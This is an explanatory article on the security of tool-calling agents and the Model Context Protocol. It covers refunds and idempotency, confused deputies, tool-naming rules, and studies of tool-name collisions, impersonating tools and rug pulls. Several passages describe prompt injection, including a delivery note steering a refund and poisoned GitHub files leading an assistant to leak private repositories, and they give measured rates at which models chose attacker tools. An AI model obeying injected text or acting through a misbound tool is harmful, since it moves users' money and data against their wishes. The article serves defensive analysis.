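# Security of tool-calling interfaces that let language model agents change things

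## How a model's tool call becomes an action

A language model produces text. Developers let it issue refunds, edit files or delete database records by connecting it to ordinary software through a tool-calling interface. The model's output names a function and supplies arguments, and a program outside the model runs that function. Such a function is called a tool, and a model that works through a task by calling tools over several steps is called an agent. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the older arrangement, in which the model lists the steps and the user carries them out one by one. With tools, the model's output can take effect without a person carrying it out. Security then depends on the software that connects the model to its tools, which determines which tools the model can call, what code runs for each tool name and what checks happen first.

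Much of that software now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, a developer connecting a model to an order system usually wrote a connector for that one pairing. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and that December Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated installs inflate such counts, so they measure use only loosely, but the protocol is plainly no longer niche.

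The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, shows it the tools and forwards its calls. The MCP overview gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as an example. A tool server is a program that offers tools to a host. A client is a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server, and from here on "host" includes its clients. The MCP architecture page makes the host responsible for security policy, consent and the user's authorization decisions. An application can also define tools in its own code without a protocol, and the sequence below stays much the same.

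### A refund from start to finish

In an invented example, a shop's support agent has a tool, `orders_refund(order_id, amount)`. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The lamp cost £40 and was part of order 4417, which totalled £95.

The host begins by asking the tool server for its tool definitions. Under the current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition holds a name, a description, a schema for the arguments and some optional fields, among them labels about the tool's behaviour. The shop's server returns this:

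```json
{
  "name": "orders_refund",
  "description": "Refund a paid order, in full or in part.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Pounds" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The developer of the tool server wrote this text, and whoever operates the server can change it later. The protocol includes a notification for such changes. The host then places the definitions in front of the model. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, OpenAI's platform puts them in the system message, which also carries the application developer's instructions. A host can drop or rename a tool, but any description it passes on unchanged reaches the model from a trusted position, even if nobody at the shop has read it. *MCP-38* (Shen,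 Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol does not validate this free text and that the argument schema's own description fields can hold more of it.

Next, the model emits a call. It consists of a name and some JSON, a standard text format for structured data:

```json
{ "name": "orders_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "4417", "amount": 40 } }
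```

The model composed these values from the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the server's description and the results of any earlier lookups. Everyone who wrote part of that text had some influence on the call. The schema constrains only the call's form. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls conform to the schema, which guarantees that the amount is a number, but a wrong amount such as 4000 would still conform.

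The host now looks up the tool's name. OpenAI's sample code does this with one branch for each known name and an error for anything else. The host's developers wrote the lookup, but the names in it may come from tool servers. MCP has rules about which names are valid. Because the name alone selects the code, a mix-up over names can send a well-formed call to the wrong program.

Before forwarding the call, the host may run an access check, meaning any mechanism outside the model that determines whether the call may proceed. The shop could set up a permission rule that refuses refunds above £50, or an approval prompt that shows a support worker the order and the amount. Whoever configures the host writes such rules and can loosen them. These checks are optional. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it uses the word "should", which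 allows exceptions in a technical standard.

If the call gets through, the tool server runs the handler, the code that produces the tool's effect. In this example, the handler reads the two arguments, builds a request to an outside payment service and attaches a credential, a secret key that the shop obtained from that service. The server's developer wrote the handler and the shop's administrators chose the key, and the model has access to neither. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself and receives only the schema and the returned result. The model therefore relies on the description for its information about the tool, and the protocol does nothing to ensure that the description matches the code. A tool described as refunding an order could also close the customer's account.

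The payment service accepts the key, moves £40 and returns a report. The money has already moved when the handler wraps the report in a result and the host adds that result to the model's context. The model then either answers the customer or emits another call. A result can contain text written by different people. For example, a lookup of order 4417 would return prices written by the shop and a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout.

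Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers. The operation has usually finished by the time the application receives the response, so the application gets a record of the call but has no opportunity to stop it.

### Reading, changing and repeating

A state-changing action is a call that alters data, money, access or infrastructure. Web standards have long made the same distinction for requests between programs. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a page for web developers, defines a request method as "safe" if it leads to a read-only operation. The server may still write a log entry, but the caller has not asked for any change. Read-only calls can still cause harm. In their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that permission to access a document need not include permission to transmit it, and an agent that can read customer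 records and also send email can leak them through two calls that each look routine.

State-changing actions differ among themselves in ways that matter for how strictly to check them. An action is destructive if it removes or overwrites something. It is reversible if a later action can restore the earlier state. It is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. These properties come apart, as a few tools the shop might offer show:

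| Tool | Destructive? | Reversible? | Effect of a second, identical call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No | Nothing to reverse | None |
| Set the delivery address | Yes, it overwrites the old one | Yes, if someone kept the old address and the parcel has not left | None |
| Delete an order record | Yes | Only from a backup | None |
| Refund £40 | No, it adds a transaction | Only by charging the customer again | Another £40 leaves the shop |
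| Send an email | No | No | A second email |

Deletion is idempotent, so it is safe to repeat, but the first call may already have done permanent damage. A refund destroys no data, but the shop cannot simply take the money back, and repeating the call costs it more money.

Network failures can lead a model to repeat a call that already succeeded. Suppose the payment service refunds £40 but its reply gets lost. The handler gets a timeout, which would look the same if the refund had not happened. It reports an error, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. The model makes the same call again, and the customer now has £80. If the payment service had a rule against refunding more than the customer paid, it would not block the second refund, because the order came to £95. It would block only a third. *API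 idempotency*, a documentation page from the payment company Adyen, says the company's accounting rules handle most potential double processing of changes to payments. Partial refunds like this one could be among the exceptions.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key. According to *Idempotent requests*, from the payment company Stripe, the caller attaches a unique string to its request, and Stripe stores the status and body of the first response under that string. If a later request has the same key, Stripe returns the stored response and does not repeat the operation. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, also from Stripe, explains that when a reply is lost, the server answers the retry from its stored copy and the customer is charged only once. The same mechanism would keep the refund at £40.

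If the handler makes a new key for every incoming call, the payment service treats the model's retry as a new request and may issue a second refund. To prevent this, the handler has to recognise that both calls are for the same refund and attach the same key to them. A key tied to the complaint the agent is handling works better than one built from the order number and the amount, which would also block a legitimate second refund of £40 for another broken lamp. Stripe also compares the parameters of a repeated request with those of the original and returns an error if they differ, so a retry for £45 with the same key would fail. Stripe may discard keys once they are 24 hours old, after which a reused key starts a new operation. An agent that resumes an unfinished task two days later could therefore issue the refund twice.

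Some tools avoid the problem because they are idempotent by design. If a tool sets the total refunded on an order to £40, for example, repeating the call leaves the total at £40.

### Whose authority a call uses

The payment key in the example works for every order the shop has taken, but the customer is entitled to a refund on one order at most. Most of what can go wrong with tool calls comes from this kind of gap between what a program has the authority to do and what the person it serves has the authority to do.

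The standard answer is the principle of least privilege, under which a program holds only the permissions its task requires. An agent that tells customers where their parcels are, for example, does not need permission to issue refunds. Zhou and Zhang explain why this principle is hard to apply to agents. Conventional software follows a call graph that programmers fixed in advance, so an administrator can work out which permissions it needs. An agent chooses its steps as results come in, and two routes to the same goal may require different permissions. Permissions narrow enough to be safe can therefore block useful work, while permissions broad enough for every plausible route exceed what any single task needs.

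A program with authority can become a confused deputy when it acts for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident behind the name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, where it stored usage statistics, and it also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the system's billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so a check of the compiler's permission alone would let the write through.

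The shop's tool server is in the same position as the compiler. A customer whose return period has ended isn't entitled to a refund, but the server holds a key that can pay one, and the payment service checks only that the key is valid. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security vendor Semgrep, contains a forecast that agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates". A security vendor has an interest in that forecast, but the mechanism does apply to agents. Guidance in the Model Context Protocol specification covers the identifiers that tools hand out for things like shopping baskets. It describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability" and says the server should check on every call that the caller may use it. The server should treat order numbers the same way. However, the caller is often the shop's agent rather than the customer, so the server can make this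 check properly only if the customer's identity is sent with the call.

An attacker can steer the deputy through prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. In the shop, the model could take a sentence in an order's delivery note as an instruction to pay a refund. Shen and colleagues trace the weakness to the lack of any boundary between instructions and data at the protocol level. They describe an incident from early 2025 in which attackers placed malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When a developer's assistant read such a file through one tool, the content led it to use a second tool to send out data from private repositories. Both tools worked as designed, and the agent had legitimate access to everything it touched.

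An agent needs retrieved text, so it can't simply ignore all of it. The amount of the lamp refund, for example, should depend on the price in the order record. But Zhou and Zhang note that information may influence a decision without granting authority, so no text in the record can determine whether the refund is permitted.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. It can misread pence as pounds, confuse order 4417 with 4471, or retry a refund that has already gone through. The payment service receives the same request whether the cause is an attack or a mistake, but the remedies differ. Screening retrieved text for injected instructions does not prevent a misread amount, whereas a £50 limit on refunds restricts the damage whatever the cause. OpenAI advises developers to leave `order_id` out of the tool's arguments and let code supply it when the application already knows which order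 is under discussion. Neither a mistake nor injected text can then make the model pick the wrong order. An attacker can study a limit and stay beneath it, for instance with many small refunds. A simple mistake involves no such search for gaps, although an agent that tries one route after another following an error may find one without an attacker present.

### Four places for a check

The earliest place to intervene is the list of tools shown to the model. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server return only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so the shop's parcel-tracking agent would never see `orders_refund`. This also gives the model fewer definitions to choose among, which OpenAI recommends for accuracy. The control is coarse, because a tool is either listed or not, whatever the refund amount. A model can also emit a name that was never on its list, so hiding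 a tool only makes the call less likely unless the lookup or the server refuses unlisted names. Zhou and Zhang distinguish availability, which concerns what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which concerns what it may do.

Permission rules, approval prompts and automated classifiers check a proposed call after the model has produced a tool name and arguments and before anything runs. These checks happen either in the host or in a gateway between host and server. The July 2026 revision of MCP copies the tool's name into a header of each web request, which lets gateways authorize calls without parsing the body, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. A gateway that reads only the name can distinguish a refund from a lookup, but not a £40 refund from a £4000 one. Servers can reduce this limitation by marking individual arguments to be copied into headers too. But even a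 check with access to all the arguments of a £40 refund request on order 4417 can't determine whether the lamp cost that much or the customer had already received a refund, unless it consults the order system.

The handler can check these things against the order record, and the specification requires tool servers to validate inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. Under the 2026 revision, a server may also respond to a call by requesting further input. In the release announcement, the product head of Supabase, a database company, gave the example of a query that would delete data, where its tools could now ask the user first. But every handler needs its own correct code, so the shop depends on a developer it may never have met, and the protocol cannot force a server to meet the specification's requirements.

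The last place is the credential at the receiving service. A token or key has a scope, which is the set of operations the service will perform for whoever holds it. If the payment service issues the shop a key for refunds alone, that key cannot be used to pay out the shop's balance, even if a description is misleading, a sentence has been injected or a handler is faulty. The limit holds even if the agent reaches the service without going through the tool server, provided the agent has no key with a broader scope. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that go further and keep the credential with an intermediary, so that the agent never holds a reusable secret. But the service receives only the key and the payment details, with no information about the conversation, the return policy or the broken lamp, so it cannot distinguish a £40 refund that was due from one that was not.

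## The rules for naming tools in the Model Context Protocol

A tool's name determines which code runs and helps the model choose between tools. Administrators also use it in permission rules. For its first year, MCP had no rule for the format of tool names. Developers used different separators, capitalization and character sets, which could cause confusion and failed calls, according to SEP-986, the proposal that led to a standard format.

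### From proposal to recommendation

Contributors suggest changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). SEP-986 is dated July 2025 in the MCP index of proposals. One month earlier, a revision of MCP had added an optional `title` field for people to read, so that `name` could serve as an identifier for programs.

In SEP-986, Model Context Protocol contributors proposed case-sensitive tool names of 1 to 64 characters, using ASCII letters (unaccented A to Z), digits, underscores, dashes, dots and forward slashes. Dots and slashes allow hierarchical names such as `user-profile/update`. The contributors excluded spaces and commas because these can cause parsing problems.

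The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of 25 November 2025 adopted the proposal, SEP-986, with two changes. It allows names of up to 128 characters and removes the forward slash from the list of permitted characters. It gives no reason for either change. The proposal remains online as a historical record with its old limits, so "SEP-986" now refers to two different sets of rules. The proposal permits `user-profile/update`, but MCP's official Python SDK cites SEP-986 for a name check that reports the slash as invalid.

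Every part of the adopted rule uses the word "should", and the Model Context Protocol change list for November 2025 describes the rule as guidance. According to Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation*, the Python kit logs a warning if a new tool's name breaks the rule but registers the tool anyway. A name with spaces, 200 characters, or letters from another alphabet can therefore reach a host. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a" on screen, so two names that software treats as different could look identical to a person. The ASCII rule would exclude such pairs only where a program enforces it.

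The revision of 28 July 2026 kept the same format, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to it. The new text adds a note that names must be unique only within one server. A host that combines several servers should distinguish their tools, for instance by prefixing each name with a server identifier. The official draft has the same rules and note.

SEP-986 lists "None" under "Security Implications", on the grounds that a standard format introduces no new risks. That is reasonable for the format alone, but the proposal also recommended that old, non-conforming names keep working as aliases for at least one major version. An alias gives one handler two names, so if a rule denies only one of them, the tool can still be called by the other. The specification's naming rules do not mention aliases.

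### What model providers accept

A host passes tool names to a model through the provider's programming interface (API), which has its own naming rules. The current version of Anthropic's *Define tools* limits names to 128 characters, up from 64 in an older copy of the documentation. Both allow letters, digits, underscores and dashes, but not dots or slashes.

The OpenAI guide to function calling states no limit on the length of a tool name. In *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes a validation pattern that excludes dots, and another posts an error message for a 66-character name that gives 64 as the maximum. Documentation for an older version of OpenAI's Java library, *Class ChatCompletionCreateParams.Function*, gives the same character set and limit. Google Cloud's *Function calling reference* also sets a maximum of 64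 characters, but it permits dots and requires the first character to be a letter or an underscore.

| Rule | Maximum length | Dot | Slash | Dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-986 as proposed | 64 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MCP specification, 2025 and 2026 | 128, recommended | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 128 | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, from user reports and an older library | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Google Cloud | 64 | Yes | No | Yes |

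The specification gives `admin.tools.list` as an example of a valid name, but Anthropic's rule and the pattern quoted for OpenAI both exclude it. The code editor Cursor also filters out names with dots, according to a user's bug report, *Cursor incorrectly filters out MCP tool names containing dots (.) and hyphens*. The user quotes a warning that names may contain only alphanumeric characters and underscores.

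An agent can fail entirely because the model's API rejects one tool name. *fix(mcp): expose Anthropic-safe alias for MCP tool names* (johnkattenhorn, 2026) describes this fault in Netclaw, a project that joined the server's name and the tool's name with a slash, which Anthropic's API rejects. Once the tool list contained a single MCP tool, every turn failed, including turns that did not need it. The fix added an alias that the API accepts.

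Renaming tools can break scripts and permission rules that use the old names. Mureo, a server with 173 tools, used dotted names that worked in Claude Code but not in Anthropic's desktop and web applications. Its developers replaced the dots with underscores, so users had to update scripts that contained the dotted names. A permission rule that denies a dotted name would also match nothing after the change. Replacing dots with underscores can also give two tools the same name, as it would with `admin.list` and `admin_list`, which are both valid names.

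A server developer who wants a tool name to work everywhere can start it with a letter, use only letters, digits and underscores, and keep it well below 64 characters to leave room for whatever the host adds.

### Server prefixes

Hosts often add a server prefix to tool names, which shows where a tool comes from and distinguishes tools that have the same name on different servers. According to *MCP Tool Naming*, a tip sheet for developers, the format varies by host. Claude Code uses `mcp__server__tool`, while GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code use `server/tool`. For tools that come from a plugin, Claude Code also includes the plugin's name in the prefix. If a name is in the wrong format, it fails to resolve and no error message appears, so an agent template intended for hosts of both kinds has to list each tool in both formats.

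The prefix takes up part of the provider's character limit. For a server called `customer-records`, Claude Code's format works out as follows:

```
mcp__                  5
customer-records      16
__                     2
prefix                23

64  - 23 =  41 characters left for the tool's own name
128 - 23 = 105 characters left for the tool's own name
```

A 52-character tool name therefore fails under a 64-character limit but fits under Anthropic's current one. A 128-character name, the longest MCP recommends, fails under both.

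Developers of the website software Drupal ran into this problem when Anthropic's limit was still 64 characters. According to a Drupal issue report, their MCP module cut names to 64 characters without leaving room for the host's prefix. The name `tools_ai_agent_agent___add_default_information_tool`, at just over 50 characters, passed the module's check but became too long when Claude Code added its prefix. Drupal's *Tool names easily exceed Claude Code's 64-character limit* describes an earlier version that ended every name with an underscore and a 32-character hash, a string computed from the tool's original name. With the `customer-records` prefix and a 64-character limit, those 33 characters would have left eight for the readable part. Checking the length inside the server cannot fully solve the problem, because the server's developer does not know which prefix each host will add.

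Prefixes can also be ambiguous. Underscores are valid in names, so `mcp__a__b__c` could mean tool `b__c` on server `a` or tool `c` on server `a__b`. The Drupal name above has three underscores in a row. A host can avoid the problem by keeping a table that links each full name to a server and a tool, so that it never has to split the string.

The data company Narrative separates the MCP server's alias from the tool's name with a dash. Narrative's *Invalid caller tool name* explains that its platform treats a tool as defined directly by an application if the name has no dash. The platform rejects application-defined tools whose names contain a dash, because it could mistake them for tools from an MCP server and could not route the calls safely.

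A prefix is also only as trustworthy as the source of the server's name. Servers report their own names in the `serverInfo` field, and the July 2026 specification warns hosts not to rely on it to tell servers apart, because two servers may report the same name. A central registry could assign names, but registries have their own weaknesses. An Internet-Draft by Morrison (a working document for a possible internet standard) proposes a registry of MCP tool names. It has a section on "vendor-prefix squatting", which appears to mean registering a prefix that people would associate with another company.

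### One name, three uses

A tool's name gives the model a hint about what the tool does. Anthropic recommends starting names with the service, as in `github_list_prs` and `slack_send_message`, and says this makes the choice of tool unambiguous as the list grows. The recommendation includes no measurement of how much a prefix improves selection. Anthropic gives more weight to the description, which it calls "by far the most important factor in tool performance". OpenAI also asks for clear names and leaves developers to measure how their agents perform with different numbers of functions.

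The host looks up each tool by its exact name. Names are case-sensitive, so `getUser` and `getuser` are different tools. Before forwarding a call, the host must also remove any prefix it added to the name, because the server accepts only the name it published.

Administrators write permission rules that match tool names, and the name to match depends on where the rule applies. A rule in Claude Code might refer to `mcp__customer-records__search`, but a gateway that reads the name header would get only `search`, the short form used in the sample request in the Model Context Protocol release announcement. An administrator who copies a deny rule from Claude Code to the gateway could end up with a rule that never matches.

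The person who answers an approval prompt may see a tool's optional `title` instead of its name, and the specification does not require the two to correspond. A tool named `orders_refund` could have the title "Check order status". The person is more likely to notice the mismatch if the prompt also shows the name and arguments.

Anthropic advises developers to combine related operations into fewer tools, which leaves the model with fewer similar tools to choose between. In its example, `create_pr`, `review_pr` and `merge_pr`, which handle proposed changes to code, become one tool with an `action` argument. But an administrator can then no longer allow reviews and block merges with a rule based only on the tool's name, because both calls use the same name.

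A rule that reads arguments can still tell them apart, and so can a gateway if the server marks `action` for copying into a request header. MCP allows this copying only for strings, integers and true-or-false values. The refund tool from the previous section defines `amount` as a `number`, so the shop's developer would have to change the definition, for example to an integer number of pence, before the amount could be copied into a header.

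### Long tool lists

Tool definitions count toward the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, and OpenAI bills them as input. OpenAI suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. The mureo server alone has 173 tools.

OpenAI lets developers group related functions into namespaces such as `crm` (customer records), `billing` and `shipping`. A namespace resembles a server prefix, but it has its own description. If an application has one search function for customer records and another for support tickets, the namespaces help the model choose between them.

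Developers can also delay loading some tool definitions. OpenAI's version, tool search, works with GPT-5.4 and later models. The application marks some functions as deferred and gives the model a search tool. When the model needs a deferred function, it searches for it, and the matching definitions are added to its context so it can call the function. OpenAI recommends a short description for the namespace, which guides the search, and detailed instructions in each function's own description, which the model needs only after loading it. Anthropic has a similar setting called `defer_loading` and considers service prefixes especially important with tool search.

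Partial loading saves space but does not restrict access. If a developer defers a tool that deletes records, the model can still find it, load it and call it. An administrator who reviews only the definitions present at the start of a turn would miss some of what the agent can do. OpenAI has a separate setting, `allowed_tools`, that limits calls to a chosen subset without changing the full list, so the application can reuse cached text and lower its costs.

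MCP's provisions for long tool lists concern how the server delivers them to the host. A server can split its list into pages, and the host has to request every page to see all the tools. Since July 2026, servers should return tools in the same order each time so that cached text stays usable, and they must state how long a list remains fresh. The specification's example is 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes), so a host that follows it could keep showing the model a tool the server has withdrawn for up to five minutes, unless a change notification arrives first.

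Each list must also have a `cacheScope` label that determines whether shared intermediaries may store it. A server might tailor its list to the caller's permissions. If it labels an administrator's list "public", an intermediary could pass that list to an ordinary user's agent, revealing the names and arguments of administrative tools.

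## When two servers offer a tool with the same name

A host that connects to several servers can easily have two tools with the same name. GitHub's server and the server for Linear, a task tracker, both have a tool called `list_issues`. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference*, which reports on a survey of nearly 1,500 MCP servers, lists name collisions first among common problems.

A name collision can lead to provider misbinding, in which one server's tool handles a call meant for another's. Suppose the shop's support agent also connects to an outside server that has its own `orders_refund`. If a refund call goes there instead, the outside server receives the order number and the amount. It can also return a false success message, so the agent tells the customer about a refund that never happened.

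The model may pick the wrong tool definition from its list, or the host may run the wrong server's tool after the model has picked the right one. A more careful model makes fewer wrong choices, but it cannot stop the host from misrouting a call.

### When the model picks the wrong tool

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how often models choose an attacker's tool over a legitimate one. The attacker controls only the tools on their own server, which the user has connected to the same host as the legitimate server. The host, the model, the legitimate server and the network work normally. The attacker's tool only has to look suitable for the task, so the attack, unlike prompt injection, needs no instruction to the model.

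In the experiment, the legitimate server offered a tool called `data_fetch_and_store`, which took a dataset and a destination as arguments. The attacker's server offered one tool, and the researchers varied three parts of its definition:

- The name was either an exact copy or unrelated to the task.
- The description was unrelated, an exact copy, or a reworded version with added claims that the tool was approved or secure.
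- The argument schema was either compatible with the legitimate tool's arguments or unrelated to them.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. The researchers tested five models in their own client, not in a commercial host such as Cursor or Claude Code. In each condition, each model received ten wordings of the same request five times each, for 50 trials per model per condition and 3,000 in total. Half of the wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

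The misbinding rate is the share of all trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool. The table shows it for seven of the conditions. For Gemini and Claude, the figure in brackets is the share of trials in which the model asked the user for clarification or declined to choose. The other three models never did either.

| Name | Description | Schema | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
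|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Unrelated | Unrelated | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% (20%) | 0% (2%) |
| Same | Unrelated | Compatible | 12% | 40% | 28% | 60% (22%) | 0% (22%) |
| Same | Copied | Unrelated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% (46%) | 0% (22%) |
| Same | Copied | Compatible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% (16%) | 6% (94%) |
| Same | Claims of approval | Compatible | 96% | 100% | 100% | 70% (30%) | 26% (74%) |
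| Unrelated | Copied | Compatible | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Unrelated | Claims of approval | Compatible | 4% | 20% | 50% | 42% (56%) | 0% (22%) |

An attacker who copied only the tool's name almost never succeeded. When the attacker also copied the description and used a compatible schema, three of the models chose the attacker's tool in all 50 trials, including the 25 whose wording stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

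The schema mattered most, though only slightly more than the name. Averaged over all models and conditions, the published misbinding rates come to 35% with a compatible schema and 3% with an unrelated one, compared with 33% with a copied name and 5% with an unrelated one. When the name and description were both copied, switching from an unrelated schema to a compatible one raised the average rate from 0% to 78%. A plausible reason is that a model that already has a dataset and a destination looks for a tool that accepts both. The combination matters more than any single part, since a compatible schema never misled any model when the name and description were unrelated.

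A host that rejects duplicate names would therefore stop many of these errors but not all. DeepSeek V3 chose a tool with an unrelated name in half of the trials when the tool was described as approved and its schema fitted. Anbiaee and colleagues repeated that condition with five unrelated names, and DeepSeek chose the tool in 70% of trials on average. GPT-5.4 averaged 25%, but its rate depended heavily on the name, and it never chose the tool under one of the five names.

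When the two tools looked alike, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly asked the user which one to use. This keeps the model from silently choosing the wrong tool, but the user then has to choose between two tools whose definitions may be identical. An attacker can also make the model interrupt the user more often by offering more tools. In the condition with a copied name, a copied description and an unrelated schema, Claude asked in 22% of trials when the attacker offered one tool and in every trial when the attacker offered ten. Extra tools did not always help the attacker. In one condition, DeepSeek's misbinding rate fell from 56% to zero as the attacker added tools.

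The 100% rates should be interpreted cautiously. If two tools are practically identical, a model that picks at random should choose the attacker's about half the time, so something must have consistently favored the attacker's tool. It may have been the order of the tools in the list, which the researchers do not report varying. This client could also display both tools under the same name, whereas a host that adds server prefixes gives the model a way to tell them apart. The researchers tested a single task and warn against treating their results as a general safety ranking of the models. The experiment shows that a matching definition can mislead models, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

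### Names that are almost the same

An attacker can also choose a name that differs slightly from the real one. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MCPSECBENCH*, a set of security tests for MCP, on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor 2.3.29. They report that all three hosts chose the impostor in all 15 runs.

Fifteen successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 80%. The result for Cursor is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes Cursor's choice between similar names as random and includes an exchange in which Cursor appears to have used the genuine tool. Newer models have replaced those in the test, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

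Two add-on defences reduced the attack's success rate on OpenAI's platform, one to 40% and the other to 67%. Neither made any difference on Claude Desktop or Cursor.

### When the host runs the wrong tool

In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) compared the tool the model selected with the tool the host ran. They examined four hosts: Claude Desktop, the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, and the programming assistant Cline. They used OpenAI's request logs to see the model's exact output.

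In one test, two servers each offered a tool called `send_email`. Cursor added server prefixes and presented the tools to the model as `mcp_email-mcp-server_send_email` and `mcp_mcp-tools_send_email`. The model selected the tool from `mcp-tools`, but Cursor ran the one from `email-mcp-server`.

Cursor ignored the prefix when it carried out the call and ran the first `send_email` in its list, which followed the order of the servers in the user's configuration file. Li and Gao ran each experiment five times for every pairing of host and model, and found this fault only in Cursor. The model was not at fault, and an approval prompt showing the name it selected would have misled the user about which server would receive the call.

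The same fault has also occurred without an attacker. In *MCP tools with name conflicts aren't routed correctly*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that a call to Linear's `list_issues` went to GitHub's tool of the same name and failed because that tool requires an `owner` argument. When the user reversed the order of the servers, calls meant for GitHub went to Linear.

That user got an error message, but if both servers accept the same arguments, the call can succeed on the wrong server. This is likely when someone runs two copies of the same server, such as one for each account or machine. The user who started the thread *CRITICAL BUG* was running commands with full administrator rights on several machines, and calls meant for one server went to another listed earlier in the configuration file. With a fault like this, a command to delete files on a test machine could delete them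 on a machine that customers depend on.

Cursor appears to have fixed the fault only in part. When Li and Gao reported it, Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue, although a reply in *CRITICAL BUG* called it critical and promised to escalate it. The later history comes from other forum threads:

- In *MCP Tool Routing Ignores Server Name When Multiple Servers Expose Same Tool*, a user reported the fault in version 2.2.44, a build from 24 December 2025. The reply said that the team was working on a fix.
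- A reply in *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system* said that version 2.3.21 had fixed it. However, everyone who had confirmed the fix was using local servers, and the reply allowed that it might not cover remote servers reached over HTTP.
- In *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools*, a user with the same servers on two machines reported that the fault was still present in version 2.3.41, a build from 16 January 2026.

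These threads do not show whether a later version fixed the remaining cases. Users can check their own setup by adding a harmless tool to two servers under the same name and having each copy return the name of its server. The forum replies recommend giving each tool a unique name or running one server at a time.

Other hosts have handled duplicates differently. In July 2025, the code editor Zed (2025) fixed a fault that had stopped tools from working when two servers used the same name. The automation product n8n stops with an error and asks the user to rename the tools, according to a user's post, *Resolving Tools Name Conflicts with Multiple MCP Node in AI Agent*. An error is inconvenient for someone who needs both servers, but it is much safer than running the wrong tool.

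### Why a name is not an identity

Anbiaee and colleagues describe the information that a host has about a tool *t* as a set:

```
attr(t)  = { name, description, schema, other metadata }
attr+(t) = { name, description, schema, other metadata, verified provider }
```

The tool's own server supplies everything in the first set, so another server can copy all of it. The second set adds a fact that a server cannot establish just by asserting it. Any server can say in a tool's description that the tool comes from a well-known company, whether or not that is true.

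A server's name does not prove who made it either. Li and Gao studied MCP servers on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, where developers add endings such as `-mcp` and `-mcp-server` to a product's name. They found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Many of these packages probably come from independent developers with no bad intent, but someone looking for a company's official server cannot identify it from the name.

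A tool can also change while keeping its name. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a tool that downloads desktop wallpaper. The user approves it, and weeks later the provider changes the server's code so that the tool also uploads financial documents. A host that stores approvals by tool name will not ask the user again. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Yang and colleagues tested a server that was harmless at first and then began extracting data. The attack succeeded in 73% of runs on OpenAI's platform and in 93% on both Claude Desktop and Cursor, with 15 runs on each.

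Someone other than the original developer can make the change. Many public directories of MCP servers only link to code on GitHub. In mid-2025, Li and Gao found 212 listings whose GitHub accounts no longer existed and whose account names anyone could register. In another 304 cases, the developer had renamed the account and left the old name free. Whoever claims such a name can publish different code at an address that users already trust. Some users start their servers with a command that fetches the latest version each time, so they can receive the new code without choosing to update.

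After a server is removed, its tools' names remain in earlier conversations. Li and Gao found that models sometimes picked such a name from the conversation history, and none of the four hosts checked that the tool still existed before attempting the call. These calls failed, but if another server had since offered a tool with the same name, a host that matched only on the name could have sent the call to that server.

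### Binding each call to a server

The lookup table that resolves ambiguous prefixes also prevents the Cursor fault, because it records which connection each tool came from:

| Name shown to the model | Connection | Name on the server |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp_github_list_issues` | `github` | `list_issues` |
| `mcp_linear_list_issues` | `linear` | `list_issues` |

When the model outputs a name from the first column, the host finds the matching row and sends the call over that connection. If the host searches only the third column, it finds two matches and may take the first. A user in *Support for multiple instances of the same MCP* inferred from Cursor's behaviour that it was doing this, and worked around the problem by adding the database's name to each tool's name. The same user reported that Claude Desktop handled the original setup correctly.

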